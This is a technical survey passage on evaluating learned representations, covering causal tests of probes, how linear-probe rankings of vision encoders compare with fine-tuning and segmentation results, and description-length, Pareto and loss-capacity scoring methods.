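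*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a probe that detects true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden vectors down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The features that best matched the probe's direction and those that most affected the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that matched only the probe's direction changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

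A ranking of models by probe accuracy can differ from a ranking by how much the models use the probed information. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured both for relations such as a place and the region it belongs to. Linear probes could read the relations in all four models. Changing the representations along the probe's directions had a considerable effect on word predictions in Llama 3.1 8B, but often had little effect in Qwen3 14B, despite reasonable probe accuracy.

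### Why removing one direction is not enough

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that information usually survives when researchers delete the direction that a linear probe reads. A network may therefore still need the information even if its performance hardly changes after the deletion, though researchers often conclude that it doesn't. Suppose that a network stores a label *y* twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read the second just as well.

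Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even, following a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In one network, a probe scored 98.7% on the odd-or-even task before the deletion, and a newly trained probe scored 98.8% afterwards.

A better test is to delete the probe's direction, train a new probe, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Random deletions of the same size serve as a control, because removing many directions can damage a network whatever they contain. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while the random deletions removed at most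 3.9%. The networks did rely on information that the simpler test had made look unimportant. (In many runs Jiang reached the limit of 100 deletions before the probe fell to chance, so some of the information was still there.)

The order of layers can also depend on whether they are ranked by probe accuracy or by the effect of deleting the probe's direction. When Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to count bracket depth, probe accuracy was highest in the last layer, at 98.8%, but deleting the probe's direction reduced performance most four layers earlier, by 30 points.

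Repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can read. In one of Jiang's runs, a fresh probe's accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell to 51.4%, practically chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have stored the answer in a non-linear form or computed it in a later layer. Jiang considers removing non-linear information an unsolved problem, partly because earlier researchers found that blocking one kind of non-linear head didn't block another.

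### When a non-linear head passes a causal test

Causal tests have shown non-linear heads reading information that didn't control the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained MLP heads to predict, from the hidden vectors at the end of a prompt, which animal a language model would name in its next sentence. If the heads had found the model's plan, replacing those vectors with ones from the end of another prompt should have made the model name that prompt's animal. This appeared not to happen, even though the swap covered every layer in which the plan could have been.

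*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that an edit based on a flexible head may change a property more completely but may also damage other parts of the representation, which makes any change in the network's behaviour hard to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found this trade-off in all the leading methods it compared. Non-linear edits were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers, but not in later layers.

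*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a causal test can become meaningless if it allows enough flexibility. The test compares a network with a hypothetical algorithm. A trained, reversible map first converts the network's hidden vector into new coordinates, some of which should correspond to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the vector back and lets the network finish. If the output matches what the algorithm would have produced after the same swap, the test counts it as a success.

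Researchers normally use a linear map. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. In their experiments, non-linear maps succeeded even on networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With non-linear maps, Pythia models with random weights passed the test 100% of the time.

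Non-linear maps also erased differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, for two of the three algorithms tested, linear maps succeeded much less often in the third layer than in the first. Non-linear maps succeeded nearly perfectly in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing the map requires perfect knowledge of the network. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, but the maps in their experiments worked on new examples. They consider the older dispute about head complexity unresolved, and argue that it now applies to causal tests too.

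Training still affected their results for the simpler maps. In the largest Pythia model they tested, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and a linear map came close only at the end. The untrained network is therefore a useful control for causal tests as well as for accuracy. Li and colleagues' Othello heads pass this check for accuracy, since the MLP head's lowest error was 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the untrained one. The most flexible maps on Pythia fail the causal check because they succeed whether or not the network has been trained.

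## Whether the linear order predicts fine-tuning and other tasks

A linear ranking can describe frozen representations accurately and still mislead people who use the encoders differently. Many users fine-tune the encoder, which changes the representation, and others need to outline or locate objects instead of naming them. The linear order predicts fairly well how frozen encoders will rank at classifying new kinds of images. It predicts their order after fine-tuning less well, and it is nearly useless for some tasks that depend on where things are in an image.

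### Early evidence from synthetic images

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, pretrained small networks on computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and cars. Synthetic pictures gave them as many labelled examples as they wanted, so they could measure the benefit of pretraining as a saving in labels:

U(n) = n̂/n − 1

Here n is the number of labels used to fine-tune a pretrained network, and n̂ is the number that a network trained from scratch needs to reach the same accuracy. If fine-tuning on 100 labels works as well as training from scratch on 500, the utility U is 4.

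The comparison covered four pretraining methods. AMDIM learns by comparing altered copies of an image, and CMC by comparing its colour channels. Rotation predicts how far an image has been turned, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image and reconstructs it. Averaged over eight versions of the dataset, linear accuracy was 84.9% for AMDIM, 82.3% for CMC, 48.8% for the VAE and 32.5% for Rotation. After fine-tuning, however, AMDIM consistently had lower utility than CMC and even Rotation, the method with the lowest linear accuracy.

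When Newell and Deng froze most of the network and fine-tuned the rest, the methods with the highest linear scores lost the least accuracy.

Four methods are too few to estimate how often fine-tuning changes the order. The order mattered less as labels became plentiful, because every method's utility fell towards zero. The order also depended on the task, with CMC best at recognising objects and their orientation, Rotation at segmentation (labelling each part of the image), and AMDIM at estimating depth.

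### MAE and MoCo v3

A better-known reversal involves the masked encoder MAE and the joint-embedding encoder MoCo v3. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAE and compared it with MoCo v3 and BEiT, another masked encoder, which predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. All three encoders in the table are ViT-L transformers pretrained on ImageNet, although BEiT's codes come from a network trained on 250 million other images. The last two columns give average precision for drawing boxes around objects in COCO and mean intersection over union (mIoU) for segmenting ADE20K, both of which are sets of scene images. The mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder for every column except the first.

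| Encoder | ImageNet, linear (%) | ImageNet, fine-tuned (%) | COCO boxes | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| MAE | 75.8 | 85.9 | 53.3 | 53.6 |
| BEiT | 52.1 | 85.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

MoCo v3 ranks first under the linear probe but last on everything else. BEiT scores 25.5 points lower than MoCo v3 under the linear probe but about 4 points higher on both COCO and ADE20K. Poor tuning probably does not explain the COCO and ADE20K results, because He and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each encoder.

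Partial fine-tuning trains the last few layers of the encoder and keeps the others frozen, which shows how much of the encoder has to change before MAE takes the lead. A ViT-L has 24 blocks, each with an attention part that mixes information between patches, followed by a small MLP that processes each vector separately. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after partial fine-tuning for a version of MAE with a shorter pretraining schedule.

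| Part of the encoder that is trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5 |
| MLP in the last block | 79.1 |
| Whole last block | 81.0 |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9 |

Training only the last MLP amounts to putting a non-linear head on a frozen encoder, except that the head starts from pretrained weights. This closes about half the gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning. Training the whole last block also changes how the network combines information from the patches, much as an attentive probe does, and closes about two-thirds of the gap. MAE beat MoCo v3 in every partial fine-tuning setting, by 2.6 points when four blocks were trained.

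Some of the first jump may come from the training recipe. For partial fine-tuning, He and colleagues used heavier image augmentation than for the linear probe and chose the best of three training lengths. But they found that regularisation generally harms a linear probe, so using the same recipe for both might not have been fairer.

Experiments by He and colleagues on MAE's design suggest why the linear score can change so much with little effect on fine-tuned accuracy. During pretraining, a decoder turns the encoder's output into pixels, and they discard it afterwards. Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised linear accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With a shallow decoder, the encoder's last layers have to specialise in reconstructing pixels, which makes their output less useful to a linear probe. This does little harm to fine-tuned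 accuracy because fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task.

Kaiming He and colleagues call linear and fine-tuned accuracy largely uncorrelated. Across the 19 versions of MAE in their table of design choices, the Spearman correlation is weakly positive, at 0.35. Predicting codes instead of raw pixels lowered linear accuracy from 73.5% to 71.6% but raised fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 85.3%, so choosing between these two designs by linear accuracy would have meant rejecting the one that did better after fine-tuning.

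### Predicting results on new datasets

The evidence for linear probes looks better when they are used to predict how encoders will do on other image datasets. Marks and colleagues scored their 26 encoders on ImageNet with a linear probe, with kNN, and by fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They then applied linear probes, kNN and full fine-tuning to eleven other datasets and compared the rankings.

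The ImageNet linear ranking was the best predictor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 averaged over the datasets and the three scoring methods. The kNN ranking was almost as good, at 0.84. These averages slightly overstate how well both methods predict general usefulness, because two of the three scores being predicted also came from frozen encoders.

Fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels was the best predictor of fine-tuned accuracy on new datasets. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the new datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so the number of fine-tuning steps is closer to that in the 10% test. Another possible reason is that they normalised the features for the probes but not for fine-tuning.

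Full fine-tuning accuracy on ImageNet predicted encoder rankings less well than linear-probe accuracy did, even when the encoders were later fine-tuned on other datasets. On datasets with new categories, its ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the fine-tuned ranking, and the rankings from both probes had higher correlations. Several encoders had almost the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet but very different fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. ImageNet has more than a million labels, so fine-tuning on it may compensate for weaknesses in pretraining that reappear on a smaller dataset. The MAE results therefore don't justify replacing the linear probe with full fine-tuning on ImageNet as a general test.

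When the categories were new, the linear ranking on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.95 with kNN rankings and 0.62 with rankings under full fine-tuning. All the predictions were less reliable when the categories stayed the same but the style of the images changed. Whether the new categories were broad or as narrow as species made no notable difference.

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, compared 13 self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all ResNet-50s, on 11 classification datasets. By their published scores, the ImageNet linear ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the average linear ranking on these datasets and 0.79 with the average fine-tuned ranking.

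Switching from linear probes to fine-tuning on the same 11 datasets reverses 20 of the 91 pairs of encoders (22%). DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV keep the first two places, but SeLa-v2 rises from ninth to third. How often a pair reverses depends heavily on the size of the linear lead:

| Lead in average linear accuracy | Pairs | Reversed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 18 | 8 (44%) |
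| 2 to 5 points | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| Over 5 points | 56 | 6 (11%) |

An encoder that leads another by less than two points with a linear probe is barely more likely than not to stay ahead after fine-tuning. Six larger leads are also reversed, and five of these reversals involve PCL-v1, which rises from last place to ninth after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is also an imperfect way to rank representations. On the object dataset VOC2007, MoCo-v2 scored 82.7% with a linear probe but 71.7% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could in principle have at least matched the probe by leaving the encoder unchanged, so overfitting or unsuitable settings must have caused the drop. Some of the 20 reversals may therefore disappear with better fine-tuning.

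The linear order can fail to predict results on unfamiliar images, even when the encoder stays frozen. Ericsson and colleagues tested 14 encoders on medical photographs of skin, using 20 labelled examples per class and a classifier that picks the class whose average vector is nearest. MoCo-v1, which ranks 13th on ImageNet, came first with 53.8%. SwAV, which ranks second on ImageNet, came 12th with 47.1%. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.20 across all the encoders.

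### How much the architecture explains

Researchers often attribute MAE's large improvement under fine-tuning to its pretraining task, reasoning that masked encoders learn strong features that a linear probe can't use, while joint-embedding encoders learn features that suit a linear probe. Marks and colleagues argue that architecture explains much of the difference. In their results, the vision transformers all had higher fine-tuned accuracy than the trend across all the models would predict from their linear scores. Masked encoders are usually vision transformers, whereas many joint-embedding encoders are ResNets, so comparing the two families partly means comparing architectures.

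DINO and MoCo v3 have each been used to pretrain both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, so the two architectures can be compared under the same pretraining method. For both methods, the ResNet-50 was below the trend line relating fine-tuned accuracy to linear accuracy, and the ViT-B was above it. The change of architecture probably caused this difference.

This shows that the architecture matters, but so does pretraining. The table compares four ViT-B encoders on ImageNet, using linear scores collected in *Stare at What You See* (2022) and fine-tuned scores from He and colleagues.

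| Encoder | Pretraining | Linear (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | joint embedding | 78.2 | 82.8 | +4.6 |
| MoCo v3 | joint embedding | 76.7 | 83.2 | +6.5 |
| MAE | masked | 68.0 | 83.6 | +15.6 |
| BEiT | masked | 56.7 | 83.2 | +26.5 |

The two masked encoders improve far more than the two joint-embedding encoders, although all four have the same architecture. Marks and colleagues go too far when they conclude that architecture rather than pretraining method explains the difference, because neither of the methods they tested on both architectures uses masking.

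Four of the six pairs in the table reverse order under fine-tuning and a fifth ties, but the fine-tuned scores differ by at most 0.8 points, compared with 21.5 points for the linear scores. A ViT-B trained from scratch reaches 82.3%. For someone with all of ImageNet's labels and an encoder of this size, the choice between the four methods makes little difference. It matters more for larger encoders such as ViT-L, where MAE beats MoCo v3 by 1.8 points.

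### Segmentation

Marks and colleagues tested only classification. For segmentation, a linear probe predicts a class for each patch from that patch's vector, and the evaluator enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image.

Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *How to Benchmark Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation?*, ranked ten vision transformers on ADE20K by fine-tuning each with a linear layer on top. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time and measured how much the ranking changed using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the number of reversed pairs can be calculated from τ.

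| Change to the procedure | Kendall's τ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder (linear probe) | 0.47 | 12 of 45 |
| Use street scenes (Cityscapes) | 0.56 | 10 of 45 |
| Use object photographs (PASCAL VOC) | 0.78 | 5 of 45 |
| Use smaller patches | 0.78 | 5 of 45 |
| Use larger encoders | 0.87 | 3 of 45 |
| Use the Mask2Former head | 0.87 | 3 of 45 |

Replacing the linear layer with Mask2Former, a large non-linear head with about 14 million parameters, reverses only 3 pairs, whereas freezing the encoder reverses 12. When the encoder can adapt to the task, the choice of head has little effect on the order, presumably because the encoder's own layers can provide the non-linearity that a linear head lacks.

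Freezing the encoder did not save much computation either. The linear probe took 60% as long to train as full fine-tuning, and Kerssies and colleagues recommend against using it as a substitute. They ran each experiment with three random seeds but did not tune the settings for each encoder. A single learning rate can suit some frozen encoders much better than others, so a tuned linear probe might have agreed with fine-tuning more often.

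Medical images show a similar contrast between classification and segmentation. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compares eight encoders on chest X-rays. The tasks were to detect and outline a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), to detect an enlarged heart, and to outline the heart. Classification is scored by AUROC and segmentation by the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap from 0 to 1.

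| Task | Linear scores | Fine-tuned scores | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pneumothorax | 0.870 to 0.964 | 0.869 to 0.965 | 1 of 28 |
| Detect enlarged heart | 0.842 to 0.945 | 0.872 to 0.940 | 4 of 28 |
| Outline pneumothorax | 0.219 to 0.433 | 0.254 to 0.476 | 5 of 28 |
| Outline heart | 0.890 to 0.942 | 0.908 to 0.961 | 13 of 28 |

Fine-tuning reverses the order of 9% of encoder pairs in classification and 32% in segmentation. On the heart-outlining task, SigLIP2, a general-purpose encoder, rises from joint last to second, while Ark+, a medical one, falls from fourth to last. Most of the fine-tuned scores on that task are close together, so the choice of encoder has little practical effect. The true number of reversals could be higher on all four tasks because Li and colleagues used a very low learning rate (one ten-millionth), which kept the encoders close to their pretrained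 state.

Li and colleagues call linear probing a reliable proxy for feature quality because encoders with low linear scores improved more after fine-tuning. This shows that the linear score predicts how much an encoder needs to adapt, but not that the encoders keep their order after fine-tuning. If weaker encoders improve more, they can overtake stronger ones.

The X-rays also show one reason why a good classifier may be poor at outlining. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Linear probes detected 84% to 97% of small pneumothoraces when a tube was present, but only 44% to 58% when there was none. An encoder that represents tubes well can therefore score highly in classification, but information about the tube does not help a head trace the edge of the trapped air.

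Developers still use linear probes to compare new encoders on segmentation. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that its encoder, LingBot-Vision, scores 53.5 mIoU on ADE20K with a linear probe, 1.3 points behind a large version of DINOv3 and 4.2 points ahead of PEspatial. These figures are useful to anyone who will keep the encoder frozen, but the results from Kerssies and colleagues give little reason to expect a 1.3-point gap to remain after fine-tuning.

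### Image generation

Developers also use encoders to help train image generators. In representation alignment, a generator learns both to produce images and to make its internal patch vectors resemble those of a frozen encoder. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) tested 27 encoders with generators of three sizes and found that encoders with higher ImageNet linear accuracy often led to worse images, although developers had generally assumed they would lead to better ones. The encoder from SAM2, a model that outlines objects, gave better results than encoders whose ImageNet accuracy was about 60% higher.

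Spatial structure, meaning how the similarities between patches are arranged across an image, was a better predictor. This makes sense because the generator has to learn where things go as well as what they are, while an ImageNet probe reads one vector for the whole image. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) builds on this result and argues that matching patches one at a time does not transfer all of the spatial structure. The linear ranking fails here because it measures the wrong property. The representation itself does not change, since the encoder stays frozen throughout alignment.

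### Where the linear order is a fair guide

The linear order is a reasonable guide for choosing a frozen encoder to classify images that resemble the test images, even if the categories are new. It can mislead when the images are very different, as the skin photographs show. A linear probe on a few hundred labelled examples of the images to be classified would be an easy and more relevant check.

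For fine-tuning a classifier, the linear order can rule out clearly weaker encoders of the same architecture and pretraining family. It doesn't reliably separate the best encoders, and it is likely to rank masked encoders too low. Fine-tuning the few best candidates on a small share of the labels is a better way to decide. For segmentation, detection or image generation, an ImageNet linear score is a poor basis for choosing an encoder, and it is better to test the candidates on the task itself.

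Small leads deserve particular caution. In the results from Ericsson and colleagues, nearly half of the leads under two percentage points disappeared after fine-tuning. Most recent self-supervised methods improve ImageNet accuracy by only about one point over their predecessors, according to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025).

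## Scores that use more than one head or sample size

Most of the scores so far come from one head trained on one number of labels. Some researchers have proposed combining several sample sizes or heads so that a ranking depends less on either choice, though the combined measures require other choices.

The table compares two representations, P and Q, on a task with two equally common classes. It shows a head's loss on new examples, in bits per label, after training on different numbers of labels. The numbers are invented.

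| Representation | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A head trained on representation P improves quickly but soon levels off, while one trained on Q improves slowly but ends up much better. Their learning curves cross somewhere between 100 and 1,000 labels, so an evaluator with 100 labels would choose P and one with 1,000 would choose Q.

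### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a representation by how far it lets a head compress the labels. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. A label to which the head gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to send, so the head's total cross-entropy is the length of the message. The receiver also needs the head, and online coding provides it without sending any weights:

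1. The sender transmits a first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Sender and receiver train identical heads on the labels sent so far, using the same algorithm and random seed.
3. The sender encodes the next block with that head's probabilities.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until no labels are left.

For P, the first 10 labels cost 1 bit each. The head trained on those 10 encodes the next 90, and the head trained on 100 encodes the last 900:

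10 + 90 × 0.50 + 900 × 0.40 = 415 bits.

The same sum for Q is 10 + 81 + 450 = 541 bits. P therefore has the shorter description length on 1,000 labels, although a head trained on all 1,000 does far better with Q. With 10,000 labels, Q has the shorter description length, at 1,441 bits compared with 3,835 for P. Like the loss, description length depends on the size of the dataset, but its order changes at a larger size because it also counts the early losses.

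Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which measures the head's complexity directly. Its length is the expected cross-entropy plus the divergence between a distribution over the head's weights and a prior agreed in advance. The code is longer when the head needs many precisely set weights.

They tested both codes on the layers of ELMo with real part-of-speech tags and with the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. The head was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell, the first number is for real tags and the second for random ones.

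| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the head is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. The variational code also removes units that the head doesn't need. On layer 0, it left 33 and 49 units in the head's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

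Description length also separates layers 1 and 2 more clearly than accuracy does. Their accuracies are so close that changing the random seed can reverse the order, while their description lengths differ by about 20% and stayed in the same order across five seeds. Description length ranks layer 1 first, whereas selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random labels, would put layer 2 first.

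The two codes don't always rank layers in the same order. In a second experiment, on seven language tasks, layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task by the variational code. By the online code, layer 2 is slightly better at recognising named entities and classifying relations between words, and it is also more accurate on both. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse on all seven tasks, which is true only of the variational code.

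An evaluator who uses description length must still choose a head. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) combine the forecasts of several heads instead of relying on one. Suppose that a linear probe and an MLP start with equal weight and assign probabilities of 80% and 60% to the correct label. The combined forecast is 70%, which adds 0.51 bits to the description length. The linear probe's weight then rises to 57%. The method next adjusts the weights to allow for a change in which head is best, so the MLP can take over quickly once there are enough labels to train it well.

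The result is a single ranking and a record of which head predicted best at each sample size. The evaluator has to choose the set of heads and how readily the method switches between them. Li and colleagues prove that the combined code comes close to the best sequence of heads, but acknowledge that neural networks don't meet all the proof's assumptions. The combined score is also of limited use to someone who can deploy only a linear classifier.

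### Setting a target loss

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object to any score tied to a fixed number of labels. Such a score always produces a ranking, even if no representation can solve the task with that many labels, and the ranking can change when more labels are added.

They illustrate the first problem with strings of d zeros and ones, where the label indicates whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the string itself. The noisy copy gives the same accuracy however many labels there are. An algorithm that solves linear equations can identify the hidden positions exactly from d independent strings and their labels. The noisy copy therefore gives higher accuracy when labels are few, and the string gives higher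 accuracy when there are many more than d.

Whitney and colleagues propose that the evaluator choose a target loss ε and measure how hard it is to reach. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the head's expected loss is at most ε. Surplus description length adds up the loss above the target:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n labels. The table applies both measures to P and Q with 1,000 labels, using the same blocks as before.

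| Target loss | Surplus, P (bits) | Surplus, Q (bits) | Labels needed, P | Labels needed, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 91 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | more than 215 | 341 | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |

For Q at a target of 0.20, the sum is 10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.7 + 900 × 0.3 = 341. P hasn't reached that target, so we can only compute a lower bound on its surplus. Once a representation has reached the target, more labels don't change its score. But the order now depends on the target, with P ahead at 0.45 and Q ahead at 0.20.

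Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on handwritten digits, using MLP heads with two hidden layers. They compared raw pixels with representations from a network trained to classify small colour photographs and from a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the digits. Losses are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and the target loss was 0.1.

| Measure | Photograph network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
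| Loss, 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss, 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | more than 1,705 |
| Labels needed | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the VAE has the lowest loss, but none of the three representations is close to the target, and the new measures give only lower bounds. With 31,936 labels, the photograph network is clearly best. The order of the other two depends on the measure. Pixels have the lower loss and reach the target first, while the VAE has the shorter description length. Surplus description length can't rank these two, because the VAE's score is known only as a lower bound, and that bound is below the pixels' score.

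For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. A developer can instead take the target from the product's requirements, such as 80% accuracy. If no model can reach the target, both measures are infinite for every representation. The choice of head also remains open, and Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several heads as future work.

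In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that surplus description length requires effectively unlimited data and a best achievable loss that may be unknown. Their version instead subtracts the final model's test loss, which is always available. On 1,000 labels this gives 415 − 380 = 35 bits for P and 541 − 100 = 441 bits for Q. The measure shows how much the head has learned from the labels. It can't rank representations, because a useless one and one from which the head learns the task almost at once both score near zero. Donoway and colleagues designed it to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had.

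### Accuracy against complexity

An evaluator can also keep the labels fixed and vary the head. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train many heads on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A head is Pareto optimal if no other head is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal heads form a frontier. If the frontiers of two representations cross, the better representation depends on how complex a head the user can accept. The area under a frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, gives a single ranking, but Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting it without the curves.

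The evaluator has to define complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues use the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they shuffle the training labels and measure how many of them the head can memorise.

When labelling parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes were less accurate with BERT than with two much simpler representations, fastText's fixed word vectors and word identity alone. This held at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since looking up each word's usual tag labels 72% to 87% of words correctly, depending on the language.

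They therefore recommend a harder task, full dependency parsing, in which the head must predict the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. The table shows the Pareto hypervolume with memorisation as the measure of complexity. The random representation gives each word a fixed random vector.

| Language | Random | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
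| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads in every language except Marathi.

Both measures of complexity, nuclear norm and memorisation, depend on the representation as well as the head. Halving every feature doubles the nuclear norm that a probe needs to make the same predictions. The word-identity representation has a further advantage because its vectors were trained along with the probe, and the norm doesn't include them. In part-of-speech labelling, a head on BERT can memorise different random labels for different occurrences of a word, but a head on fastText can't, because it receives the same vector each time the word occurs.

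### Loss-capacity curves

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, plot a head's test loss against its capacity, such as the number of weights in an MLP or the depth of the trees in a random forest. They summarise the curve in two numbers. Informativeness is 1 minus the lowest loss at any capacity. Explicitness measures how little capacity a head needs to get there:

E = 1 − area / (½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*))

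The area lies between the curve and the representation's own lowest loss, from the smallest capacity κ₁ to the capacity that gives this loss. κ_T is the largest capacity tested, ℓ_b is the loss of a trivial guess, and ℓ* is the best possible loss.

For capacities of 1, 2 and 3, with ℓ_b = 1 and ℓ* = 0, a noisy representation whose loss is 0.3 at every capacity has an area of zero and a perfect explicitness of 1. A second representation, with losses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, has an area of 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 and an explicitness of only 0.25, even though it allows perfect predictions at capacity 3. Ranking by explicitness alone would therefore be misleading. The second representation ranks higher on informativeness, with a score of 1 compared with 0.7 for the first.

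Eastwood and colleagues tested several representations of photographs of a robot arm, using heads that predicted properties such as the object's colour and the height of the camera. Two of the representations were artificial, one made by adding noise to the true properties and the other by mixing them in weighted sums. The third kind of head in the table, random Fourier features, puts a linear classifier on top of random non-linear features.

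| Representation | Informativeness, MLP | Explicitness, MLP | Explicitness, random forest | Explicitness, Fourier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy properties | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mixed properties | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Raw pixels are more explicit than the VAE for MLPs and random forests, but much less explicit for Fourier features. The pixels score high with MLPs partly because Eastwood and colleagues count only the weights beyond those of a linear probe, and a linear probe on thousands of pixels already has many weights. The ranking was nearly the same on linear and logarithmic scales of capacity, except for raw pixels with an MLP.

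Across 30 autoencoder representations, explicitness with MLPs had a correlation of 0.96 with the average performance of linear probes on 14 other tasks. This is weaker support than it seems, because those tasks used the same properties. In half of the tasks, the probes predicted a weighted sum of the properties, and in the other half they predicted whether one property was above its median.

### Splitting the error into four parts

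Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, keep the linear probe and ask where its errors come from. They split the error on ImageNet into four parts, which they estimate as follows:

1. Approximation error is the training error of a supervised network with the same architecture. It shows what the architecture can't do even when it trains on the labels.
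2. Usability error is the additional error of a linear probe on the frozen encoder, trained and tested on the same ImageNet training images.
3. Probe generalisation error is the further increase when the probe is tested on training images that the encoder has seen but the probe hasn't.
4. Encoder generalisation error is the rest of the error on the ordinary test images, which are new to both.

The split shows why MAE trails MoCo v3 under a linear probe. Both encoders here are ViT-B, and the errors are in percentage points.

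| Part of the error | MAE | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Usability | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Probe generalisation | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Encoder generalisation | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Total | 34.0 | 23.9 |

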